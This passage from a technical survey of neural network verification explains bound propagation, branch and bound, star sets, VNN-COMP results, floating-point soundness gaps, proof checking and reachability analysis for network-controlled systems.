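The $x$ cancels, which could not happen with intervals, and the bound equals the true maximum. This proves the property without any split. The same network is the first test in alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier, which requires proving that $y$ stays below 2. Linear bounds prove this easily, while intervals narrowly fail to.

For a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output:

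1. It starts with the quantity to bound, such as the difference between two of the five ACAS Xu scores, written as a linear formula in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. It substitutes the formula for $z$, which gives a linear formula in the outputs of the previous layer, and repeats step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
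4. It then has a bound of the form $c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_n x_n + d$. To find the maximum over the input region, it takes the upper end of each range where $c_i$ is positive and the lower end where it is negative.

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN first has to run this procedure for the ReLUs in each hidden layer in turn.

Zonotopes are a related way to track dependence, and the tools PyRAT and CORA rely on them. A zonotope describes each number as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Let $x = e$, where $e is one of these unknowns. The first ReLU's output lies in the band between $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, so we can write it as $e/2 + 1/4 + e_1/4$, where the new unknown $e_1$ covers the width of the band. The second ReLU's output is $-e/2 + 1/4 + e_2/4$. Their sum is $1/2 + (e_1 + e_2)/4$, which lies between 0 and 1, and both bounds are exact.

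### Choosing the slopes

The upper line is fixed, but the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. CROWN usually sets $\alpha$ to 1 if the positive part of the range is longer than the negative part, and to 0 otherwise. This choice can make the bounds very loose.

Suppose the same network has $x$ between −1 and 0.8, and we want a lower bound on $y$. The first ReLU has the range $[-1, 0.8]$, so the rule gives it slope 0. The second has the range $[-0.8, 1]$ and gets slope 1. This gives $y \ge -x$, and since $x$ can be as large as 0.8, the bound is −0.8. If both ReLUs had the same slope, whatever its value, the two terms would cancel and the bound would be 0, the true minimum.

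α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as numbers to optimise and improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A verifier can stop after ten steps, or after one, and lose only tightness. An unfinished simplex search, by contrast, usually proves nothing. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a guide for users of the company's MATLAB software, notes that α-CROWN needs more memory and time than CROWN. Both are incomplete: they can fail to prove a property that holds.

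The 2026 competition gives a good idea of how often that happens. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for a violation, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if neither proves the property. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

### Splitting the problem

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of open cases. It calculates bounds for each case and removes the case if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise, it splits the case and adds the parts to the list. It also runs the network on selected inputs, since a single violation ends the search.

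In the example, one cut at $x = 0$ is enough to rescue the interval method. In each half, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. Poor bounds with a split have achieved the same as good bounds without one, and a verifier can often trade one for the other. Agate, an unfinished tool that David Shriver entered in 2026, used only interval bounds and cuts of the input region. It proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties, well ahead of SuperSimple with its much better bounds. (Agate still came last overall, because a bug spoiled its counterexamples.)

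A verifier can split the range of an input, as in this example, or split a ReLU into the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$.

Cutting an input's range makes the region smaller, which can tighten the bounds on every neuron at once. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. The cutting is also not guaranteed to end. If the output reaches the permitted limit somewhere, the pieces around that point can keep shrinking without establishing whether the property holds there.

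Splitting on a ReLU makes it linear in both cases, however many inputs the network has, and the search always ends, as in Reluplex. But one split may do little to tighten the bounds on other neurons, and a large network can have many thousands of unstable neurons.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, and neuron splitting suits most others. PyRAT follows this rule, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, while CORA splits inputs and neurons together. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2026, turn on input splitting for ACAS Xu. With their settings, which MathWorks reproduces, the verifier processes up to 1,000 pieces at a time. It starts with plain CROWN bounds and switches to α-CROWN only if the problem is still unsolved after 20 rounds. With five inputs, it seems better to calculate quick bounds for many small pieces before spending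 time on tight ones.

### Using a split inside the bounds

After an input split, the region is still a box, with a range for each input, so the last step of CROWN works as before. Neuron splitting instead limits each case to the inputs for which a hidden ReLU's $z$ has the sign assigned to that case. This region is usually not a box, and the last step of CROWN does not account for the sign condition.

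In the example, suppose the first ReLU is active, so that $x \ge 0$, and the second ReLU's lower line has slope 0. The linear bound is then $y \ge x$. Over the box from −1 to 1, this gives only $y \ge -1$, because the box still includes negative values of $x$, which this case excludes.

A linear programming solver would add $x \ge 0$ as a constraint. β-CROWN gets the same effect by changing the formula. Since $x$ is not negative here, subtracting $\beta x$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the right-hand side, so

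$$y \;\ge\; x - \beta x = (1 - \beta)\,x$$

is also a valid bound. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes $y \ge 0$, which is exact. In this tiny network a better slope would have done just as well. In general, though, slopes alone cannot express what a split on a hidden neuron implies about the inputs. β-CROWN adds one such term for every split, carries it back through the layers with everything else, and optimises all the $\beta$s and $\alpha$s together. For ReLU networks, MathWorks describes the combination with branch and bound as complete.

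The α,β-CROWN team has since extended this core. The verifier can derive extra constraints that rule out combinations of ReLU states, and on smaller networks it can pass the problem to an exact integer programming solver. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use linear constraints to shrink the regions that the search still has to cover. If a bound proves that part of a region contains no violation, the verifier can remove that part before it splits the rest. The team reports in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this cut running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

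### Exact sets of outputs

Another group of tools calculates the set of all possible outputs. The best known are nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, which also produced the cruise-control results described earlier. Both represent sets as "stars". A star is a centre $c$ plus a combination of directions $v_i$, with linear constraints on the coefficients $s_i$:

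$$\{\, c + s_1 v_1 + \dots + s_m v_m \;:\; C s \le d \,\}.$$

To pass a star through a linear layer, the tool multiplies the centre and the directions by the weight matrix, adds the bias to the centre and leaves the constraints unchanged. The result is another star. At each ReLU, the tool checks whether the input $z$ can be both positive and negative within the star. If so, it splits the star into two copies, adding the constraint $z \ge 0$ to one and $z \le 0$ to the other, and sets that coordinate to zero in the second copy.

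The example starts with the star $x = s$, where $-1 \le s \le 1$. The inputs to the two ReLUs are $s$ and $-s$. The first ReLU splits the star at $s = 0$. In the part where $s \ge 0$, the second ReLU's input is never positive, so it outputs 0 and $y = s$. In the other part, $y = -s$. Together the two stars give exactly the outputs from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but the tool needed only two stars because it never creates a star for a pattern that cannot occur.

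If a property fails, NNV can use exact sets to construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, which is more useful to an engineer than one bad example. But every unstable ReLU can double the number of stars, and the tool must solve linear programs to find which ReLUs are unstable. Both tools therefore begin with approximations that take less computation. NNV first simulates some inputs to look for a violation, then tries increasingly precise approximate sets, and uses exact sets only as a last resort.

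### From ten days to under two minutes

The ACAS Xu networks and properties have not changed since 2017, which makes them convenient for tracking progress. Reluplex took 244 hours in total for 166 problems.

In 2018, a group at Columbia University released ReluVal, which computes interval bounds that keep track of the inputs and repeatedly halves the input region. The group reported that it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. In 2019, Katz, Barrett and colleagues released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, which kept the simplex core but added reasoning about bounds across the whole network and could work on parts of a problem in parallel. They also extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which is where the competition's total of 186 comes from. In 2020, nnenum introduced faster ways of enumerating stars. α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou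 and colleagues note, and again in 2026.

The 116-second limit comes from a competition rule that caps the combined time limits for one set of problems at six hours. A tool that solves all 186 problems therefore needs at most six hours, excluding start-up time, and probably far less. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and now takes less than two minutes, a speed-up of at least 1,500-fold. Some of that speed-up is due to hardware, as the three tools that solved everything ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU).

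### How the competition works

VNN-COMP began in 2020. Each team submits a verifier, and the organisers run all of them on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with a GPU or one with more CPUs. A benchmark is a set of related problems with time limits. Anyone can propose one, and it enters the main ("regular") track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

A verifier earns 10 points for each property it proves and each violation it demonstrates, and nothing if it gives up or runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run every submitted counterexample through the network, so they can catch a false claim of a violation. They usually discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. They scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Faster answers have earned no bonus since 2025.

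In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). In 2025, there were seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 points, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228), CORA (987), NNV (796), nnenum (740) and SobolBox (593). Kaulen and colleagues also published a second ranking that allows for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples. In that ranking, NNV and nnenum swap places and the rest of the order is the same.

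The table compares nine of the 2026 tools on the ACAS Xu problems.

| Verifier | Main method | Proved (of 139) | Violations found (of 47) | Overall place, 2026 | Overall place, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with optimised slopes, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, stars and exact solvers | 139 | 47 | 2 | – |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 3 | 3 |
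| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with bounds | 139 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| NNV | stars | 130 | 47 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | zonotopes, branch and bound | 137 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splitting | 54 | 38 | 9 | – |
| nnenum | stars, with cheaper approximations first | 139 | 44 | 11 | 6 |
| Agate | intervals, input splitting | 85 | 0 | 13 | – |

These results probably overstate the tools' performance slightly. The 186 problems are the same every year, and teams can choose settings for each benchmark, so they can tune a verifier on the exact problems the organisers will run. An engineer with a new network has no such settings. NeuralSAT's developers do no tuning, and their tool still proved every ACAS Xu property that holds.

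How easily a property can be proved also depends on the network's particular weights. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University contributed a benchmark called Relusplitter, which takes existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. So having only five inputs and 300 ReLUs does not guarantee a quick proof.

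### Why the best tools use GPUs

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the strongest tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues found the same a year later. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the GPU machine. PyRAT came third in 2025 without a GPU, but its developers also switched to using one.

The main reason is that computing linear bounds consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and the verifier performs the same ones for every case, with different numbers. A GPU can therefore process a thousand cases together. Simplex suits a GPU poorly because each pivot depends on the result of the one before, and two cases soon need different pivots. Gradient steps for the slopes and the $\beta$ terms are also matrix multiplications, so the tighter bounds run on the GPU too.

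Bound propagation is also easier to extend than Reluplex, which was designed around the two linear pieces of a ReLU. To handle another function, such as a sigmoid or a sine, a bound propagation tool needs a line above it and a line below it, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The library behind α,β-CROWN covers convolutional layers, recurrent networks and transformers in this way. This coverage matters a great deal for the overall score, since a tool gets no points on a benchmark it cannot handle.

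A GPU is not essential for ACAS Xu, though. nnenum proved all 139 true properties with stars on ordinary processors, and its one wrong answer and three missed violations were all among the other 47. It finished eleventh overall because many networks in the other benchmarks are far larger and it entered only 13 benchmarks.

A competitive verifier no longer takes years to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN and solved every ACAS Xu problem.

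## Whether a verifier's answer holds for the deployed network

The best verifiers now solve every ACAS Xu problem in under two minutes, but their answers may still not hold for the network running on an aircraft. The proof is about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while an onboard computer rounds its results. The verifier is also a large program that may contain mistakes.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, itself runs in floating point, the standard rounded arithmetic of computers, so it is also subject to rounding error. They added checks on this error, which they said raised confidence in the results without guaranteeing soundness.

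### How rounding changes an output

The result of adding floating-point numbers can depend on the order of the additions, because each number has a fixed number of significant digits and the computer rounds each sum to fit. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

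Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. A neuron adds many weighted inputs, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. When a processor works in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

A tiny error in an acceleration command usually does little harm. But ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a tiny error can reverse the turn if "left" and "right" score almost the same.

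Verifiers use floating point too. The careful ones round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds always contain the exact result. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such bounds can still miss the number that the deployed network produces. Let $\omega = 2^{53}$, the point at which the 64-bit format can no longer tell $\omega + 1$ from $\omega$. Suppose a neuron computes

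$$1 + 1 + \omega - \omega.$$

In this order every step is exact, and the verifier computes an output of 2. A computer that starts with $\omega$ loses both 1s to rounding and outputs 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would also give 2. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one.

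### Networks built to fool a verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard had already used rounding errors to find inputs that proved two verifiers unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Szász and colleagues built sums like the one above into a network that recognises handwritten digits, as hidden switches. Each sum has one value on some computers and another elsewhere, and the second value makes the network give wrong answers. They made five such networks. In two, the sum's value depends on the precision, and in the other three it depends on the order of additions.

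The networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. In one network, the switch turned on in five of the eight set-ups the group tried. With PyTorch on a GPU, that network worked normally when it processed ten images at a time but failed when it processed one.

The group then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, part of the tool that wins the annual competition. They ran one of the eight in three configurations. All the verifiers missed the switches that react to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of addition. That last switch did not activate in any of the eight set-ups, but other orders of addition would trigger it.

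This is strong evidence against trusting a network from someone who might have tampered with it. It is much weaker evidence about a network that a manufacturer trained in good faith, because the switches rely on enormous numbers that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The rounding error of a sum, whatever order the terms are added in, is at most about the product of the number of terms, the relative error of one step, and the sum of the terms' absolute values. For a 32-bit neuron with 50 inputs, as in the ACAS Xu hidden layers, this bound is about three millionths of the sum of absolute values. Later layers can enlarge the error, so an engineer would have to track it through the whole network.

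If the rounding error has a known bound, a large enough margin in the proof can account for it. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for some turn always exceeds the score for "clear of conflict" by at least 0.01, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.004. Rounding can then reduce the difference between the two scores by at most 0.008, so the turn still scores higher on the deployed computer.

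Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one to require strong assumptions about the computer, ideally that it always performs the same operations in the same order. Bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows this order and uses the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which other researchers have bounded the rounding error. A dedicated flight computer should meet such conditions more easily than a GPU server.

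Running a verifier on a GPU can also weaken its guarantees. Ladner and colleagues quote PyRAT's developers as claiming floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

### What the competition's error counts mix together

The mismatch also appeared without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, once with an exact check of each counterexample and once with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track, with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues for the same tools.

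| Verifier | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The 2025 total rises from 62 to 495 with the tolerance, but most of the increase has little to do with bugs. SobolBox made 382 of the 433 additional errors, all 382 on one sentence-classification benchmark. It samples the network at many points and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. NNV's 19 errors are all on one image benchmark and probably come from its method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

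The exact check accepted false proofs. Under this check, NNV got credit for 190 proofs on that image benchmark and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. That is 219 results for 200 problems, so at least 19 problems counted as both proved and violated. With the tolerance, NNV's 19 contradicted proofs counted as errors.

A tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the loosened one. PyRAT's two errors may have arisen this way.

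The organisers changed the rules again in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the required value by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details, because the reference computer also rounds.

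The counts also combine false proofs with claims of a violation that lack a valid counterexample. False proofs are much more dangerous because they could lead someone to deploy an unsafe controller, while anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network. The bug in Agate's counterexamples contributed to its 955 incorrect results in 2026. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, most of the 2026 errors came from the sentence benchmark, and the published counts do not separate the two kinds of error.

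### Tests with known answers

Usually nobody knows the right answer to a hard verification problem, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks address this by constructing problems from known answers.

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench from networks with counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. In 2025, all 50 problems had a counterexample, so every reported proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, and CORA found none and reported 18. The two tools had earned points for these 30 false proofs under the exact check, and the proofs count as errors only in the scoring with tolerance.

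The 2026 version has 60 problems, and only some contain hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports every property as violated will now be wrong on some of them. α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, found 45 violations and got the remaining problem wrong. NeuralSAT made eight errors. Vibecheck solved 53 problems and made no errors on this benchmark or in the rest of the regular track.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester took another approach with SAT ReLU. He generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a ReLU network with 2 to 100 inputs. The construction is similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Each network has a second output that must not be positive, which rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. In 2025, NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN solved all 100, while SobolBox got 33 wrong. In 2026, CORA made one error.

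Such tests are good at exposing bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still fail on another network. They also check each counterexample on one reference computer, so they would miss a switch triggered by a different computer.

### A proof that a small program can check

Verifying the verifier would remove the doubt about bugs, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature tool. The alternative is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can check. An error in the verifier then leads to a rejected proof, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

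The verifier needs such a proof only when a property holds, and the proof must then justify every case the verifier ruled out. Marabou's proof consists of a tree of cases and a set of multipliers for each case at the end of a branch. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the Farkas lemma guarantees that they can be multiplied and added to produce an obvious contradiction, and these are the multipliers Marabou records.

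For example, the small network from the earlier sections computes $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The claim is that $y$ cannot reach 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1.

1. The verifier records a split on the first ReLU, with one case for $x \ge 0$ and one for $x \le 0$. The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything.
2. In the case $x \ge 0$, the checker confirms that the first ReLU outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, which gives $y - x = 0$.
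3. The verifier supplies the multiplier 1 for each of three constraints: $y - x = 0$, $x \le 1$ and $-y \le -1.5$. The checker adds them up. All variables cancel, leaving $0 \le -0.5$, which is false, so the case has no solution.
4. In the case $x \le 0$, the equation is $y + x = 0$. Adding $-x \le 1$ and $-y \le -1.5$ gives the same contradiction.

The checker does not need to know how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers. It only multiplies, adds and compares.

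The proof checker built into Marabou can also make rounding errors because it is a C++ program that uses floating point, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers therefore wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a functional language in which they could calculate precisely and prove the checker sound. It was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

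*PICID* (2025) describes it as the only formally verified one so far, and adds that it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. This limits it to small networks. PICID tries to avoid this problem by using Alethe, a standard proof format for which checkers already exist. It merges proofs from Marabou and the SAT solver CaDiCaL into a single file. In its developers' tests, it clearly outperformed one existing neural network verifier and one SMT solver that produce proofs in the same format.

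The other difficulty is proof size. A proof has to account for every case in the search, and it also contains facts that the verifier derived but never needed. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove these facts and other unnecessary dependencies. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. That increase is relative to a verifier that already produces proofs, so the increase over one that produces none is larger.

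*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to shorten proofs by replacing the network with a simpler one. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the simpler network, and the other shows that the simpler network's possible outputs include all those of the original. The work is still in progress.

In 2025, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who work on NeuralSAT, also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require them for properties that hold.

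### Networks inside a proof assistant

Marabou's proofs follow its simplex-based search, while the fastest tools rely on bound propagation. *TorchLean* (2026) brings bound propagation into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Developers normally export a network to a file and have to trust that the verifier's interpretation of the file matches the running program. *TorchLean* instead defines the network once, as a graph of operations, and uses this definition both to run the network and to state properties about it.

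TorchLean includes interval bounds and CROWN's linear bounds. An outside program can calculate the bounds. A checker in Lean then repeats the calculation for each operation in the graph and accepts the bounds only if the results match. Uses of TorchLean differ in how much Lean proves and how much it takes from outside programs, so "checked in Lean" does not always mean the same level of assurance.

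Even a correct proof of this kind may apply only to the ideal network. A Lean proof that covers the deployed network needs a precise description of rounding. *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic for Lean, but an engineer would still have to establish the order in which the aircraft's processor adds the numbers, or prove the property with a margin large enough to cover the rounding error from any order.

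## Computing where a network-controlled system can go

Even a correct proof about the deployed network covers only one decision at a time. To prove that two cars never touch, a verifier has to follow the network and the plant together from every starting state. The standard way is to compute reachable sets, each of which contains all the states the system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period that the computation covers.

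### One control period at a time

A digital controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between. Let $\tau$ be the control period, $N$ the network and $f$ the plant's equations of motion. The closed loop, as Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, define it, is essentially

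$$u_k = N(x(k\tau)), \qquad x'(t) = f(x(t), u_k) \quad \text{for } k\tau \le t \le (k+1)\tau.$$

Simple fixed functions often convert the state into network inputs and the network's outputs into commands. In the standard cruise-control test case, the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, and one such function computes the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. The equations assume that the network takes no time to compute its command.

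No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it reaches a given state. Tools therefore compute over-approximations, which are sets that contain the true reachable set and may be larger. They work in a cycle:

1. Take a set $X_k$ that contains every state the system can be in at time $k\tau$. At the start, this is the initial set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for the states in $X_k$. This is the open-loop problem, and tools solve it with the same methods as before.
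3. Push the states and commands through the plant's equations for one control period. This gives a "flowpipe", a chain of sets that covers every moment of the period, and a set $X_{k+1}$ for its end.
4. Check the flowpipe against the specification. For a safety property, it must not touch the forbidden states. If the system has to reach a target, one of the sets must lie entirely inside it.
5. Repeat the cycle from $X_{k+1}$.

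*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) handles step 3 by treating the command as an extra state variable with the equation $u' = 0$. A tool for ordinary differential equations can then handle the whole period without having to model the network.

The method is sound because, if $X_k$ contains all the true states at one sampling time and steps 2 and 3 leave nothing out, then $X_{k+1}$ contains all the true states at the next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, call the two possible answers PROVEN and UNKNOWN. Only PROVEN is conclusive, because a tool returns UNKNOWN both when the system is unsafe and when it is safe but the computed sets are too large. To find real violations, tools simulate individual runs. CORA,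 a tool from the Technical University of Munich, then repeats the reachability computation for the violating run, because a simulation is not sound.

### How correct sets become useless

Consider a plant with one state variable and the equation $x' = u$, and a control period of one second. Holding $u$ constant for a second gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k.$$

Let the controller be a network with two ReLUs that computes

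$$u = -0.5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, -x),$$

which equals $-0.5x$. The state therefore halves every second. If it starts in $[1, 1.2]$, it is in $[0.5, 0.6]$ one second later.

Suppose the tool for the network outputs only the exact range of the command $u$, which is $[-0.6, -0.5]$. The tool for the plant then has this range and the range of $x$, which is $[1, 1.2]$, but no information about which command goes with which state. It has to allow for values as low as $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and as high as $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Neither can occur, because the network gives the command −0.6 only when $x$ is 1.2.

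If the current interval has width $w$, the range of commands has width $w/2$, and adding the two gives an interval of width $1.5w$. The computed width grows by 50% at every step, while the true width halves.

| Step | True set | Computed set | True width | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 1.2] | [1, 1.2] | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.7] | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.3] | [0.05, 0.5] | 0.05 | 0.45 |
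| 3 | [0.125, 0.15] | [−0.2, 0.475] | 0.025 | 0.675 |
| 7 | [0.0078, 0.0094] | [−1.70, 1.72] | 0.0016 | 3.4 |
| 10 | [0.00098, 0.00117] | [−5.77, 5.77] | 0.0002 | 11.5 |

Every computed set contains the true one, so the method is sound. But if the specification requires $x$ to stay below 1.5, the tool has to return UNKNOWN from step 7, although the true state never exceeds 1.2. A shorter control period increases the total growth. With $\tau = 0.1$, the width grows by only 5% per step, but ten seconds take 100 steps, so the total growth is 131-fold instead of 58-fold.

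The repair is to keep track of how $u$ depends on $x$. Write the initial set as $x = 1.1 + 0.1e$, where $e$ is an unknown between −1 and 1. All the states are positive, so the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, and the network's linear formula is exact: $u = -0.5x = -0.55 - 0.05e$. The next state is

$$x + u = (1.1 + 0.1e) + (-0.55 - 0.05e) = 0.55 + 0.05e,$$

which is exactly $[0.5, 0.6]$. The unknown $e$ is the same in both terms, so most of it cancels. This works at every later step too.

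For a larger network the linear formula is only approximate, but the repair still works. Suppose the tool can show only that $u = -0.5x + r$, where the error $r$ is between -0.01 and 0.01. If the set extends $h$ to either side of its centre, the next one extends $0.5h + 0.01$, and over many steps this distance approaches 0.02. The feedback that stabilises the system also shrinks the errors carried over from earlier steps. If the tool ignored the dependence of $u$ on $x$, the next set would extend $1.5h + 0.01$, which grows without limit as the steps repeat.

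In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in practice. They joined α,β-CROWN to Flow\*, a tool for differential equations, and passed only ranges between the two. On 29 combinations of plant, network and property, this pairing proved nothing, found two violations and returned "unknown" for the other 27. The group's own tool, POLAR-Express, keeps the dependence and settled all 29. It took about three seconds on a cruise-control problem that the pairing had not resolved after half an hour. The group built the pairing itself, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. But α,β-CROWN bounds networks very well, so the pairing most likely did poorly because of the information lost between the two tools.

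A tool can also overestimate the reachable set by ignoring dependence among the state variables. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates every state by 45 degrees per step. After eight steps, a square of starting states is back where it began. A tool that stores each set as an upright box has to draw a new box around the tilted one after every step, and each new box is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. POLAR-Express reduces it by storing the error boxes together with the matrices that act on them and computing a box only at the end.

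### Shapes that remember dependence

A box for $n$ state variables takes only $2n$ numbers, but it doesn't record how the variables depend on each other. Other representations record more of this dependence but take more computation.

The zonotopes from the section on bound propagation describe each state variable as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, as in the repaired example. Linear steps are exact and take one matrix multiplication. But a zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, while nonlinear plants and networks bend sets into other shapes. Each unstable ReLU also adds an unknown every control period, so the tool regularly has to merge some of them, which loses information about how the state variables depend on each other.

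CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the unknowns:

$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) G_i + \sum_j \beta_j H_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1].$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the vectors $G_i$ and $H_j$ are directions, and the whole numbers $E_{ki}$ are exponents. The unknowns $\alpha_k$ can appear in many terms and represent the dependence. Each $\beta_j$ appears only once and usually stands for an approximation error.

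With these sets, CORA can replace a ReLU with a parabola instead of a straight line. If the ReLU's input $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, Kochdumper and colleagues' formula gives $(z+1)^2/4$. The true output is at most 0.25 below this, so the band around the ReLU is 0.25 high, half the height that an ordinary zonotope needs. CORA uses the same $\alpha_k$ for the commands and the states, which keeps each command matched to its state.

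The drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly. Squaring a polynomial with 10 terms in the $\alpha_k$ adds up to 55 new ones, so there can be 65 after one layer and more than 2,000 after two. CORA has to keep reducing this number, and it can also switch to straight-line approximations in deeper layers. In the tests by Kochdumper and colleagues, it was faster than the other tools on all but two problems. Wang and colleagues also found it fast, but in a test with a 12-variable quadrotor its sets did not contain the simulated paths. A sound tool cannot produce this result, so there was an error either in the program or in how the group ran it.

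### Taylor models joined to network bounds

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. The polynomial's variables are time and the initial state, so the model describes how each later state depends on where the system started.

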